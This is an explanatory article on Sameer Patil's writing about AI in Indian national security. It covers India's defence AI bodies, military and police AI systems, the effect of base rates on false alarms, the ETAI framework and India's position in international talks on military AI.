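# Sameer Patil on military AI and India's defence modernisation

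## Sameer Patil and the bodies that run India's defence AI

Sameer Patil is an Indian security analyst based in Mumbai. He directs the Centre for Security, Strategy and Technology at the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a think tank with its main office in New Delhi. He writes about technology and national security, especially cybersecurity, and only a small part of his writing is about military AI. By the time he began writing about it, India's Ministry of Defence had already spent about six years setting up committees, budgets and start-up schemes to develop it.

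Military AI means AI that armed forces use for any purpose, from logistics and surveillance to weapons. One common form is the decision-support system, software that sorts data and suggests options to a commander, who makes the decision. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. Bhatt and Bharadwaj (2024), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank with an Indian centre, define lethal autonomous weapons in nearly the same way.

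### Patil's career and writings

Patil began in government as Assistant Director at the National Security Council Secretariat, in the Prime Minister's Office, where he handled the counter-terrorism and regional security desks, according to Gateway House's profile *Sameer Patil*. He then joined Gateway House, a foreign-policy think tank, as a fellow. He has a doctorate in international politics from Jawaharlal Nehru University and sits on an advisory board of RUSI, a British defence institute, according to its profile *Dr Sameer Patil*. ORF's *Sameer Patil* adds that he advises on dissertations at the Naval War College in Goa and wrote *Securing India in the Cyber Era* (2022).

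Patil wrote about defence equipment before the ministry took an interest in AI. His May 2015 policy paper for Gateway House, *Defence and India's private sector*, recommended ways private firms could help replace the forces' ageing equipment. He returns to this idea in his later account of defence AI.

In February 2024 ORF published *Future Warfare and Critical Technologies*, which Patil edited with Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan, then director of the centre he now runs. Its 13 essays cover drone swarms, generative AI, cyberspace, nuclear weapons and space. Patil wrote none of them, but he and Rajagopalan wrote the introduction. In it, Rajagopalan and Patil (2024) call lethal autonomous weapons controversial and describe a growing campaign to ban them on the ground that they violate the law of war. They observe that several countries are nonetheless trying to field such technologies as fast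 as they can. They take no side on a ban and do not discuss AI in India's own forces.

Patil's other writing on AI is mostly about general policy. ORF lists a July 2024 report on AI regulation that he wrote with Samir Saran and Anulekha Nandi, and he and Bag discussed the rivalry between the United States and China in a newspaper article. His fullest text on AI and security is a January 2025 chapter, *National Security*, in which he argues for a central directive on the use of AI in national security. He states that his concern is law enforcement and crime rather than military uses. His colleague Amoha Basrur wrote the next chapter, on military AI. In May 2026 Patil assessed the cyber side of Operation Sindoor, India's military operation of May 2025 against targets in Pakistan and Pakistan-administered Kashmir. *Operation Sindoor at One* (Patil, 2026) examines the armed forces' cyber doctrine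 at length but discusses AI only in relation to deepfakes and the difficulty of tracing attackers.

None of these texts is a study of military AI. The 2024 introduction addresses it directly, but only in a few sentences about the world as a whole, and the 2025 chapter has one paragraph on India's defence programme. ORF's detailed work on the subject is by Basrur, Manoj Joshi, Sauradeep Bag and other colleagues, whose views are not necessarily Patil's.

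### The task force of 2018 and the order of 2019

India's programme began in February 2018, when the Department of Defence Production, which oversees the arms industry, appointed a task force. N. Chandrasekaran, chairman of the industrial holding company Tata Sons, led it, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Enhancement of Capabilities of AI Technology* (2022). The group delivered its report by June. According to Indian Defence Industries' *DPSUs Complete 26 of 61 AI projects*, it recommended a high-level council and a project agency, a data management office, larger data centres with a shared network of test beds, rules for working with industry and start-ups, and AI courses in every defence training centre. The task force also asked for ₹1,000 crore (₹10 billion) a year for five years.

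Some work was under way before the ministry acted on the report. Fiinews' *Defence Ministry works on AI-based solutions* (2019) reported that a junior defence minister told parliament in January 2019 of a ₹73.9 crore project to apply AI to signals intelligence, the collection and analysis of intercepted transmissions.

The ministry responded to the task force on 8 February 2019 with a four-page order, *Implementation of the recommendations of the multi-stakeholder Task Force*, which created the Defence AI Council (DAIC) and the Defence AI Project Agency (DAIPA). Their members include the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), which runs the government's military laboratories, and the Integrated Defence Staff, the joint headquarters of the three services.

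| | DAIC | DAIPA |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Defence Minister | Secretary, Department of Defence Production |
| Official members | Chiefs of the Army, Navy and Air Force; Defence Secretary; Secretary for Defence Production; head of DRDO; the ministry's financial adviser; National Cyber Security Coordinator; Chief of Integrated Defence Staff | Additional Secretary for Defence Production; three representatives of the service headquarters; representatives of the Integrated Defence Staff, DRDO and state-owned defence companies |
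| Outside members | Figures from industry and academia | Figures from industry and academia |
| Main duties | Strategic direction; guidance on data sharing and industry partnerships; review of proposals to acquire technology and start-ups; review of ethical and safe use | Common technology and standards; ranking of projects; release of money by milestone; intellectual property rules; checks on cost, schedule and wider adoption |

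DAIC, which is to meet twice a year, sets the direction, and DAIPA turns it into projects. Neither body builds anything itself. DAIPA is called an agency, but the order sets it up as a committee, with an ex officio chairman and members who hold posts elsewhere.

India's Ministry of Defence promised DAIPA ₹100 crore a year for five years. It also told each service headquarters to set aside ₹100 crore a year from its own budget for AI applications over the same period. Together that made ₹400 crore a year, two-fifths of what the task force had recommended, though DAIC could adjust the amount. These were allocations, and actual spending may have differed. Three-quarters of the money stayed with the services separately.

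### From a service's need to a working system

On the government side, a project starts as a "use case", a task that one of the forces thinks AI could do. The order requires DAIPA to categorise and rank these cases, release funds as developers reach agreed milestones, and then review the plan for wider adoption with the system's future users. DRDO does much of the development. It has three laboratories dedicated to AI research, the best known of which is the Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics, and its other system laboratories have formed groups to add AI features to their products, according to OpenGov Asia. State-owned defence companies also carry out projects.

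Start-ups take part through a separate scheme, Innovations for Defence Excellence (iDEX), which the government launched in April 2018. A military service describes a requirement, and iDEX publishes it as an open challenge. Start-ups pitch their ideas, and the best pitch wins a grant to develop the product (Carnegie Endowment, 2023). Outlook Business' *Can iDEX Create India's First Defence Tech Unicorn?* puts the basic grant at up to ₹1.5 crore. An officer from the armed forces guides the project throughout, and the start-up keeps the intellectual property. Larger grants of up to ₹10 crore became available under iDEX-Prime in 2022, and grants of up to ₹25 crore in 2024 under ADITI, a scheme for more mature technology.

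Even with a grant, a product enters service only if the forces buy it. CESCUBE's *From Prototype to Patrol* describes a purchasing category for "Innovative Solutions" that the ministry added to its procurement rules in 2020 so that the forces could buy what start-ups had developed. The 2019 order lists start-ups among DAIPA's partners but does not mention iDEX, so it is unclear whether or how a project that DAIPA has ranked reaches an iDEX challenge.

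The Army's first offensive drone swarm, acquired in February 2023 with support from the Bengaluru start-up NewSpace Research and Technologies, shows that a young company can complete the process. Joshi (2026) reports in *AI in Modern Warfare* that the drones carry munitions, can strike at least 50 km inside enemy territory and can home in on moving armoured columns. NewSpace and two other start-ups, ideaForge and IG Drones, later gave the forces reconnaissance and unmanned support during Operation Sindoor, according to Business Today (2025).

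Many others get stuck before that point. In a September article on defence start-ups, Carnegie Endowment (2023) identified problems with procurement, funding and the military's requirements. In January 2026, Small Wars Journal (2026) found that unclear procurement plans and timelines were still holding back India's private drone makers, who need predictable orders before they invest in factories. The Army was by then giving its infantry battalions drone platoons, so demand existed, but firms could not tell how much of it would become contracts, or when.

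### Patil's account and the later record

Patil describes the task force, the council and the agency in two sentences of his January 2025 chapter. He writes that the ministry saw AI as a key dimension of *Atmanirbhar Bharat*, the government's programme of national self-reliance, and so encouraged Indian start-ups to develop applications that the military could deploy, such as autonomous systems, cybersecurity tools and speech analysis. Many of these would also suit the police, but Patil finds no similar approach for law enforcement. Even the national AI strategy of June 2018 mentions security only in general terms, such as crowd management.

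Patil cites three documents for the defence part of this account, all from the ministry, so that part is a fair summary of what the ministry set out to do. He does not claim that the new bodies have worked, and he gives no figures for money or results.

On 1 August 2022 the government told parliament that state-owned defence companies had completed 40 of the 70 AI projects assigned to them, according to India Strategic's *Enhancement of Capabilities of AI Technology*. Indian Defence Industries gives 26 of 61, presumably from an earlier stage of the same list. The Defence Minister also launched 75 AI products at a single exhibition in 2022. Completion and launch are weak measures, since a finished project may never reach a unit. Operation Sindoor provides better evidence because soldiers used the systems in combat, although the assessment is the Army's own. Joshi quotes Lt. General Rajiv Sahni,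 who then headed the Army's information systems, crediting AI tools with improving surveillance, intelligence and targeting. The tools included ECAS, which collates electronic intelligence, and Trinetra, which gives commanders a unified operational picture.

The parliamentary figures also qualify Patil's emphasis on start-ups, because the projects they cover belonged to state companies. Carnegie Endowment expected those companies to remain the main suppliers, with start-ups providing niche capabilities. Still, start-up involvement has grown. Ranjan (2026), in *Algorithms are the new ammunition. Atmanirbharta now means owning the code*, counts about 650 iDEX contracts, though only some will be for AI because iDEX funds many kinds of defence products.

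It is less clear whether all this amounts to self-reliance. In *A Halting Turn*, Mukherjee (2026), the director of Carnegie India, judges India's military reforms of the past seven years largely positive. The government has dropped its old suspicion of private arms firms, and defence exports have risen from about $60 million to $4 billion in twelve years. But he also reports concern about "white labelling", in which Indian companies import foreign systems and sell them under their own brand with little or no design work. Start-ups that do develop deployable products face a procurement system that he calls archaic and slow. He is writing about defence manufacturing as a whole, so his points apply to AI only to the extent that its makers depend on the same buyers and rules.

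India has a clearer shortfall in computing power. Joshi, Patil's colleague at ORF, says India has around 38,000 graphics processing units, the chips that train and run most AI models, with another 20,000 expected soon. China has hundreds of thousands and the United States has millions. These appear to be national totals rather than military ones, and Joshi cautions that smaller models can often do as well as larger ones or better. He advises India to concentrate on a few asymmetric capabilities rather than compete with China across the board.

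Patil also criticises the three services for not yet integrating. Without data from all of them, he argues, AI models cannot cross-reference information and the military lacks a complete operational picture. Part of his evidence is that the Air Force and Navy showed little at an AI summit in February 2026, which is weak support because a service may have good reasons for not displaying its systems. Mukherjee offers firmer evidence. India has had a Chief of Defence Staff to bring the services together since 2019, and Mukherjee sees more cooperation in procedures and operations. But the joint theatre commands that were meant to follow do not exist, and each service still runs its own commands. The ministry saw the data problem early and made data sharing one of DAIC's tasks in 2019. Joshi still lists it as unsolved seven years later, which counts against the council.

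The newest attempt at a remedy is an agreement with Sarvam, an Indian company that builds large AI models. In April, Business Today's *AI in warfare* (2026) reported talks between the ministry, Sarvam and other start-ups about a ₹300 crore defence AI centre. On 27 October Sarvam announced a memorandum of understanding with the headquarters of the Integrated Defence Staff. It runs for five years, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Inks 5-Year Pact With Defence Ministry For AI Projects* (2026). Sarvam will design and deploy applications for operations, training and decision support. All three services will have access to the same foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which developers build specific tools. Business Standard's *Sarvam to build AI framework for Army, Navy and Air Force* (2026) lists decision support, target acquisition and data fusion among the focus areas, with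 human oversight of operational decisions. Chanakya, a firewalled division of Sarvam, will do the work, using infrastructure under Indian control.

The agreement closely fits Patil's reading of the ministry's motives, including in the choice of a domestic start-up. It covers only the armed forces and their joint organisations, so it doesn't address the gap he found in law enforcement. iDEX normally ties one requirement to one challenge and one grant, but this agreement gives a single company a standing role across the services. The joint headquarters will facilitate the projects. Neither Business Standard nor the Indian news agency IANS mentions DAIC or DAIPA in its report.

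The agreement is at best a first step towards solving the problem of divided data. IANS's *Defence Ministry arm, Sarvam sign pact for tri-service AI projects* (2026) reports that lessons from one service's projects can inform the next, which would spare the forces from solving the same problem three times. But a common model does not give the Navy access to the Army's records. The services would still have to agree on what to share, in what format, and who may see it, and they cannot settle that in a memorandum with a supplier.

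## How Patil weighs AI in surveillance, decision support and autonomous systems

Patil wants Indian agencies to use more AI, under rules that India has not yet written. He takes this position in "National Security: India's Critical AI Moment", his January 2025 chapter on law enforcement in ORF's *India's AI Imperative*. Several of his criticisms could also apply to the armed forces, because police and soldiers use similar software for some tasks, but he explicitly extends only one of them to the military.

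### The case for a central directive

Patil opens with three threats that AI has introduced: disinformation using deepfakes (fabricated video or audio), AI-driven cyberattacks, and autonomous systems used by violent groups. He does not estimate how common any of them is. AI also helps the agencies that respond. For example, a police force with few analysts can use it to search large amounts of data, look for patterns and decide where to send officers.

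Police in Bengaluru already use facial recognition to flag people with a criminal history, and AI to help choose areas for extra patrols. Several state forces use Trinetra and Crime GPT, two products from an Indian start-up that reportedly hold more than 900,000 criminal records from Uttar Pradesh. Kerala's police have built a central database of offenders, which covers 150,000 people according to a newspaper headline in Patil's notes. Maharashtra has created a separate entity, MARVEL, with a management institute and a Chennai start-up, to improve its police force's intelligence work and crime prediction. Patil's examples include no error rates or counts of crimes solved, so they show that the police have these tools but not how well the tools work.

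Patil warns that officers who rely heavily on AI but understand it poorly may make bad decisions and exercise less human oversight, and that an adversary may learn to manipulate them. Software trained on thin or inaccurate data can repeat the biases in that data. He also mentions the "black box" problem, in which nobody can see how a system reached its answer, and hallucinations, in which a system produces false information. He criticises India's lack of standard benchmarks, which makes it hard for agencies to compare systems, and its lack of proportionate limits on surveillance. He points to a history of unlawful monitoring and cites a 2011 newspaper report about phone surveillance by the NTRO, a technical intelligence agency.

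Patil writes that, apart from an argument over facial recognition, India is not discussing AI for national security in public, and he makes the same criticism of military AI. This has become less true. In February 2026 a serving general spoke at a public summit about the risks of AI targeting, and a month later the joint military headquarters released a policy paper. But both times the military was explaining its own position, which falls short of a debate.

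Patil makes six recommendations:

1. Issue a central directive or regulation with guiding principles for AI in national security.
2. Support independent research on how other countries use AI in this field.
3. Identify specific uses and problems in Indian conditions.
4. Write parallel guidelines for cybersecurity and for responsible and explainable AI.
5. Explore more public-private partnerships like MARVEL.
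6. Train law enforcement officials in what AI can and cannot do.

The directive matters most, because Patil expects it to lead to testing before and after deployment, risk assessments, and checks by developers for malicious uses. He does not say who should issue it, whether it should have the force of law, or what should happen to an agency that ignores it. His fifth recommendation is in tension with his warning that private companies lead AI development and so complicate regulation. A partnership like MARVEL needs a contract that lets the police inspect and test the supplier's product, but he does not discuss one.

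His brief remarks on autonomous weapons and his essay on Operation Sindoor add little on these questions.

### Where errors enter a border alert

An invented example shows how Patil's criticisms are related. A camera and a ground radar watch a stretch of border at night. When something moves, they send a detection to a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to tell intruders from animals, farmers and blowing vegetation. The classifier either raises an alarm or does not. An operator looks at each alarm and dismisses it, checks it with another sensor or sends a patrol.

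The first risk is poor data. If the training images came from clear winter nights, the classifier may do badly in monsoon fog, and testing it on more winter images will not reveal the problem. The classifier is also opaque, because the operator sees the label "person" and a high score but no reason for either. An operator who is tired or short of time may also rely on the system too much and send the patrol because the screen recommends it.

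Suppose that the sensors produce 10,000 detections, of which 100 are real threats, and that the classifier is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It catches 95 of the threats and misses five. It also raises false alarms on 5% of the 9,900 harmless detections, which comes to 495. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

95 ÷ (95 + 495) = 95 ÷ 590 ≈ 16%

An operator who hears that the system is "95% accurate" might think that any given alarm is 95% likely to be real, when five out of six are false. Threats are so rare in this example that even a small error rate on harmless movement can produce more false alarms than true ones. At 99% accuracy there would be 99 true alarms and 99 false ones, so half would still be false.

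A second sensor helps more. If it is also right 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent of the first sensor's, it will confirm about 90 of the 95 true alarms and 25 of the 495 false ones. About 78% of the confirmed alarms are then real, though the system misses about ten threats instead of five. But two cameras in the same fog tend to fail together, which removes much of the benefit.

Training can correct the operator's misreading of "95%". It does less for an experienced operator who has chased hundreds of false alarms and no longer checks each new one carefully. The same arithmetic applies when police scan a large crowd for a few wanted people, as Delhi Police did at the G20 summit in September 2023. There, a false alarm may lead officers to stop an innocent person.

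### Akashteer, Trinetra and drone swarms

The Army's systems differ in how much they leave to the operator. Akashteer is its air-defence network. Trinetra is an application that works with Project Sanjay, the Army's battlefield surveillance system. It is unrelated to the police product of the same name in Patil's chapter. The descriptions below draw mainly on Joshi and on a February 2026 speech by Lt. General Vipul Shinghal, deputy chief of the Integrated Defence Staff, which appears in Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty* (2026).

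| System | What it takes in | What the software does | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akashteer | Data from radars and other air-defence sensors | Combines the data and links sensors to weapons | Whether to fire, under Shinghal's general rule; he does not describe the procedure |
| Trinetra with Project Sanjay | Sensor data and intelligence from the battlefield | Assembles one operational and intelligence picture | What the picture means and how to act on it |
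| Army drone swarm | Mission orders and data from the drones | Coordinates the drones and homes in on targets | Whether to launch; Joshi does not say who approves each target |

Akashteer resembles the border example, but with far less time to decide. An operator can spend several minutes on a suspicious movement near a fence but may have only seconds to respond to an incoming missile. Missing the missile is worse than wasting an interceptor, so commanders can reasonably accept more false alarms, but not many if the target might be a friendly aircraft. Shinghal describes Akashteer as "sensor and shooter fusion" and does not say how much of it is machine learning rather than ordinary automation.

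Trinetra is a decision-support system, and its errors are harder to notice because they form part of a picture that looks complete. Shinghal told a story about a commander whose software recommended an immediate strike with high confidence. The commander paused to ask what information the software lacked. Civilians had begun to evacuate a few minutes earlier, but the data did not yet include this, so the software had classified them as enemy troops. The commander delayed the strike. Shinghal gave no date or place, so the story is an illustration, not evidence that Indian commanders behave this way. He also warned that a recommendation with 90% accuracy can give a commander a "moral buffer" when the decision turns out wrong. Patil has much the same worry about police officers who depend too much on AI.

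Drone swarms take the commander further from the final decision. The Army showed 75 drones flying simulated attacks at its 2021 parade in New Delhi. The swarm it acquired in 2023 can home in on artillery positions and infantry bunkers and processes data on board the drones, according to Joshi, who also reports an Air Force contract for 200 AI-powered drones for swarm attacks. A swarm is a guided weapon if an officer picks the targets and the drones only find their way to them, but it is an autonomous weapon if the officer picks an area and the software chooses what to hit there.

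The Army's next purchase makes this more pressing. The Week's *Indian Army on the hunt for its next big AI-powered weapon* (2026) reported that in July the Army was looking for one-way attack drones that can hit targets 1,000 km away, with AI-enabled targeting that works without GPS. At the minimum required speed of 400 km/h, a drone would take two and a half hours to fly that far. The civilians Shinghal describes began to move a few minutes before the strike. Nobody will be able to call off a strike in a similar situation unless the Army keeps a working link to the drone throughout the flight.

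### Evidence from Operation Sindoor

The government presents Operation Sindoor as a success for Indian technology. The Press Information Bureau says that Pakistan sent drones and missiles towards military targets in northern and western India on the night of 7 to 8 May 2025, and that Indian defences neutralised them. It names 15 places, from Srinagar to Bhuj, and praises the "seamless integration of indigenous hi-tech systems". Lt. General Sahni's praise for the Army's AI tools is also an official claim.

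Outside analysis supports part of this. In October 2025 Carnegie India judged that the integrated air-defence network had proved valuable, and called for closer networking of platforms and more persistent surveillance. It also found that old air-defence guns, which India had been slow to replace, were a cheap way to shoot down small drones. Neither finding shows how much AI contributed. The German broadcaster DW was less favourable, describing India's later drone and counter-drone push as an attempt to close gaps that the fighting had revealed.

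Independent evidence shows that connecting sensors to weapons helped, but the claim that AI itself helped relies on the Army's own account. Better evidence would include how many drones the software missed, how many false tracks it created and how often operators overruled it. The Army has obvious reasons to keep these numbers secret, but it could share them with an independent evaluator who has security clearance.

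Another official claim has the same weakness. According to Joshi, Lt. General Dinesh Singh Rana said in February 2026 that predictive AI tools had helped the Army counter Chinese troops in the Yangtse sector in December 2022. Before Rana's statement, observers had assumed that the warning came from the United States.

Buying more systems will not by itself close the gaps. One expert Krishnan interviewed for DW considers integrating systems harder than buying them, because thousands of drones need trained crews, protection from jamming and a way to process the data they send back.

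### Basrur's separate case on military AI

Basrur, a junior fellow at Patil's centre, argues in the next chapter of the ORF volume that military AI shifts decision-making as well as operations away from humans, and that India must decide where it stands on machines that make life-or-death choices. Basrur also warns that AI could make wars more likely, escalate existing ones or reach malicious groups.

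Basrur is more concerned with capacity than Patil is. Basrur says India has less than 2% of the world's computing infrastructure and too little good military data to train models. Cyberattacks are another concern. India reported 593 in the first half of 2024, including attacks on three state-owned aerospace and defence companies. Basrur also says that no central body makes decisions on defence AI, even though DAIC has existed since 2019. This is a harsh reading of the council's role, but the services' failure to combine their data partly supports it.

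Basrur's figure for India's AI budget, less than 0.002% of defence spending, looks wrong. The same chapter reports an allocation of ₹100 crore a year, which is about 0.013% of the ₹7.85 lakh crore (₹7.85 trillion) defence budget given in Aviation & Defence Universe's *National Seminar* (2026). Adding the money promised from the three services' own budgets raises the share to about 0.05%. Basrur's point still holds, since even that is a very small share for something the government calls a priority.

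Basrur recommends a dedicated military AI strategy under the Chief of Defence Staff and the joint headquarters, along with better infrastructure, more talent and an ethical framework. These proposals mainly call for an organisation that can set objectives and direct spending, whereas Patil asks for rules that agencies must follow.

### ETAI and the 2026 policy

Neither Patil nor Basrur mentions Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI), the framework that the Chief of Defence Staff and the head of DRDO launched on 17 October 2024, three months before their chapters came out. In *Indian Defence Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Gowri (2025) lists its five principles as reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. Joshi adds that ETAI sorts systems by risk and sets out specific measures for applying the principles.

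ETAI addresses many of Patil's criticisms, at least in principle. In the border example, reliability would require tests in fog, and transparency would require an explanation of why the classifier raised an alarm. However, human control is not one of the five headings, so a system could be reliable, secure and transparent and still fire without anyone's approval.

ETAI is not legally binding either. Gowri finds that defence AI in India relies on organisations' internal practices, with no explicit regulations or statutory penalties for non-compliance. Neither Gowri nor Joshi names a system that has passed or failed an ETAI evaluation. Shinghal wants the forces to treat AI systems designed to cause harm as weapons and test them in contested field conditions, where dust, smoke and deception interfere with sensors. India may lack the facilities for such tests. Speakers at an August seminar run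 by the Army's think tank, CLAWS (2026), named testing infrastructure, execution and coordination between institutions as the country's main constraints, ahead of scientific talent.

The newer tri-service policy does mention human control. Pubby (2026), in *Killer robots, drone swarms, cyberwarfare*, an Economic Times report of 17 March, writes that the policy formally embraces lethal autonomous weapons, drone swarms, AI-powered cyber operations and predictive battlefield analysis, and that the forces are to retain "meaningful human oversight". Headquarters Integrated Defence Staff drew up the policy, which is presumably the document on AI in the military domain that a junior defence minister released on 11 March.

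The policy described work that was already under way. The HQ IDS's *Primer on AI for Armed Forces* (2020) had a section on developing lethal AI-enabled systems, and lethal autonomous weapons were one category of the 75 AI products that the ministry unveiled in 2022, as Basrur notes. A parliamentary committee has since confirmed that DRDO and state-owned companies are researching such weapons, according to Ikigai Law's *Defence Dispatch* (2026). Bommakanti (2021), in *AI in the Indian Armed Services*, found that all three services were using AI even though service and joint doctrines contained little or nothing about it.

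How much the policy restrains the forces depends on what "meaningful" means. In a UN working paper, the Government of India distinguishes between a human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop, and supports banning fully autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. A person in the loop approves each attack, while a person on the loop watches and can intervene. Both could count as oversight, but a person on the loop offers little protection if the attack is over in seconds or the link to the drone has failed.

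Indian military writers disagree about which of these to aim for. Gowri describes a gradual path from approval to supervision and then, once the forces have enough confidence in a system, to full automation with minimal human intervention. Shinghal holds that humans must always make some decisions. The Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies (CAPSS) published both Gowri's article and *Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*, which calls for a binding rule requiring two steps of human authorisation before any attack that AI recommends. That rule would suit planned strikes, including the one in Shinghal's story. It would be much harder to apply to air defence, because a missile might hit before the second approval is given.

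The policy is also weak on enforcement. In *Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, a review for the research group Security Risks Asia, Bose praises the policy's broad scope and attention to human oversight, but finds little detail on timelines, budgets or measurable indicators. Bose also wants it to cover accountability and the law of war in more depth. The policy therefore provides the strategy that Basrur called for in the chapter, but little of what is needed to direct money and check results.

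Neither ETAI nor the tri-service policy closes the gap in Patil's own subject, because both are for the armed forces. They set no rules for a state police force that buys facial recognition or a civilian intelligence agency that monitors phones. ETAI's principles of fairness and privacy would arguably matter more in these settings than in air defence, because the people the software misidentifies are mostly Indian citizens. A police version would also need independent inspectors with access to the system's records and a way for people to challenge false matches, neither of which Patil proposes. *The case for a national security law* (Business Standard, November 2026) still called for a formal strategy, stronger oversight and greater accountability across India's security institutions.

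## India's position in international talks on responsible military AI

India has not endorsed any of the three documents from REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), a series of international summits that began in 2023. But it has voted for UN resolutions on the same subject. Patil appears to have made no public statement on REAIM, India's votes or global rules for military AI, so the positions below are those of the Indian government and other analysts.

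### What the REAIM summits produced

The Netherlands and South Korea started REAIM and hosted the first two summits. Each summit ends with a document that states can endorse but that is not legally binding. The host does not need every state's agreement to publish it, so a government that dislikes the text can decline to endorse it but cannot block it.

| Summit | Document | States endorsing | United States | China |
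|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 (February 2026 count); nearly 60 (July 2026 count) | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 (February 2026 count); around 60 (July 2026 count) | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 4–5 February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the summit; 40 by 26 February; 45 by 6 July | No | No |

Most of these figures come from two commentaries by RSIS, a graduate school in Singapore, the first of which is *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). The count of 35 comes from *Military AI Governance*, a current-affairs digest by DICS. Eighty-five states attended the A Coruña summit, so even the July total was only slightly more than half of them.

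The A Coruña document adopted two of the five core recommendations that the Global Commission on REAIM, an expert body, had published in September 2025: basing military AI on ethical principles and international law, and adopting national policies that keep humans responsible throughout a system's life. It left out a permanent forum for dialogue, a shared network of experts, and a binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. RSIS did not find the nuclear omission surprising, as every nuclear-armed state, including India, had voted against or abstained on a 2025 UN resolution about AI and nuclear risk. India did not endorse the document even though it placed no requirements on India's nuclear command.

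Kenya will host the fourth summit in Nairobi on 7 and 8 April 2027. In July RSIS suggested that Kenya should stop making an outcome document the main goal and set up working groups on specific issues instead. That would suit India, which could contribute to technical guidelines without having to decide whether to sign a declaration.

### India's stated reasons

India set out its general view of military AI in its *UNSG Submission*, written for a report on the subject that the UN Secretary-General published in June 2025. India argues that the law of war already applies in full. This law requires armed forces to distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain, and take precautions before attacking. India considers human judgement and oversight essential, but it also supports the view that AI could help armed forces comply with the law.

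India wants any regulation to cover how states use AI, not the technology or its components. It opposes "stigmatization of technology" and restrictions on access for development. It also wants rules to respect national jurisdiction and take account of "relevant national capacities". India does not say what that phrase would mean in practice. It could mean giving poorer countries more time and help to set up testing centres, which would be reasonable, but it could also let a government field a weapon after weaker tests than its rivals require.

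None of this conflicts much with the A Coruña text as RSIS reports it. *India and the Global LAWS Debates*, published by MP-IDSA, a defence institute in New Delhi, describes India as championing "flexible, voluntary commitments" that enshrine human accountability. The REAIM documents are voluntary commitments of that kind, so their content does not explain why India stays out.

The choice of forum explains more of India's position. In June 2026 Ambassador Charanjeet Singh told a UN meeting in Geneva that the growing number of parallel initiatives carried a "real risk of fragmentation", according to NDTV. He wanted efforts by smaller groups of states to support the established multilateral processes, not replace them. In NDTV's account Singh does not name REAIM, but his description fits it. His objection is weaker because REAIM does not compete with the UN. RSIS calls REAIM and the UN process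 complementary, and points out that the Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored the General Assembly's resolutions on military AI. India co-sponsored the meeting at which Singh spoke, alongside those two countries.

### How India has voted at the UN

India's preferred forum for autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which states have discussed them in Geneva since the 2010s. Its expert group dates from 2016. Bhatt and Bharadwaj note that India chaired the group in 2017 and 2018, while members were developing eleven guiding principles. The CCW works by consensus, so India can block a text it cannot accept, which it cannot do at REAIM.

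The General Assembly took up the subject in 2023, and India at first resisted. Computer Weekly reported that India was one of five states to vote against the first resolution in committee, along with Belarus, Mali, Niger and Russia. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), the full Assembly adopted the resolution that December by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions.

A year later India abstained in committee on a second resolution, which created a new UN forum for discussing the weapons. In its explanation of vote, India (2024) argued that parallel processes duplicated the CCW's work. It wanted the expert group to agree first on what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. It also voted against a paragraph that it thought introduced "contentious concepts on which there is no agreement". The full Assembly adopted the resolution by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions (Human Rights Watch called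 it a record).

In November 2025 India voted yes, having voted no two years earlier. India (2025) acknowledged the sponsors' efforts to accommodate its concerns and repeated that the CCW was the right forum for the subject.

India also voted that month for the resolution on military AI in general, but abstained on two of its paragraphs. India (2025) explained that it abstained because it holds that the law of war governs armed conflict and rejects any duties under human rights law there, even where forces use AI. Human rights law generally restricts killing more tightly than the law of war does, and it also protects privacy. India would have a substantive reason to refuse a future REAIM document that relied heavily on human rights law, though it has not publicly given this as its reason for declining the first three.

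India's preference for the CCW does not explain its position on military AI other than weapons. The CCW deals only with weapons, whereas REAIM also covers decision-support software such as Trinetra. India's submission on military AI does not mention the CCW, and India could not plausibly propose it as the forum for such software.

### The Geneva decision of November 2026

The CCW's expert group finished three years of work on 4 September 2026, when it adopted by consensus a report containing elements of a possible agreement. Its chairman presented the report to the committee preparing the CCW's review conference, according to a United Nations transcript. The group deliberately left open whether the agreement would be a treaty, a political declaration or something else.

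The conference ended in Geneva on 21 November with member states agreeing to hold further talks and develop rules within two years. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Geo News, 2026), an AFP report. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the final text does not settle whether the rules will be binding. AFP does not report what India said, but India evidently did not block the outcome, since the CCW decides by consensus.

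The decision suits India because it keeps the drafting in the CCW and postpones the choice between binding and voluntary rules. But India has lost one argument for delay, because the forum it has always called the proper one has started work with a deadline. India supports banning fully autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war, so it will have to say how to establish that a weapon cannot comply, and whether it would accept a treaty containing such a ban.

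### For and against staying out

The first argument for abstention is regional security. China and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons and disputed borders with India, and China did not endorse the last two REAIM documents. Indian officials could reasonably hesitate to accept limits that China has refused, even voluntary ones. Analysts outside government also consider an outright ban on lethal autonomous weapons unlikely. Takshashila Institution's *A Proposed Stance for India on LAWS* (2025) recommends guidelines for ethical and responsible use instead.

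Defenders also fear rules that make an unequal order permanent. Their example is the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which recognises five nuclear powers and requires all other members to give up such weapons. India never joined, and in October 2025 it repeated that treaties bind states only by "free consent" (India, 2025). An AI agreement could do similar damage if it limited access to chips or models while the leading countries kept what they had. This fear fits the REAIM documents poorly, since they are voluntary and do not sort states into classes. The defenders' best reply is that voluntary norms can become requirements over time, and that a supplier might one day refuse to sell to countries that had not endorsed them.

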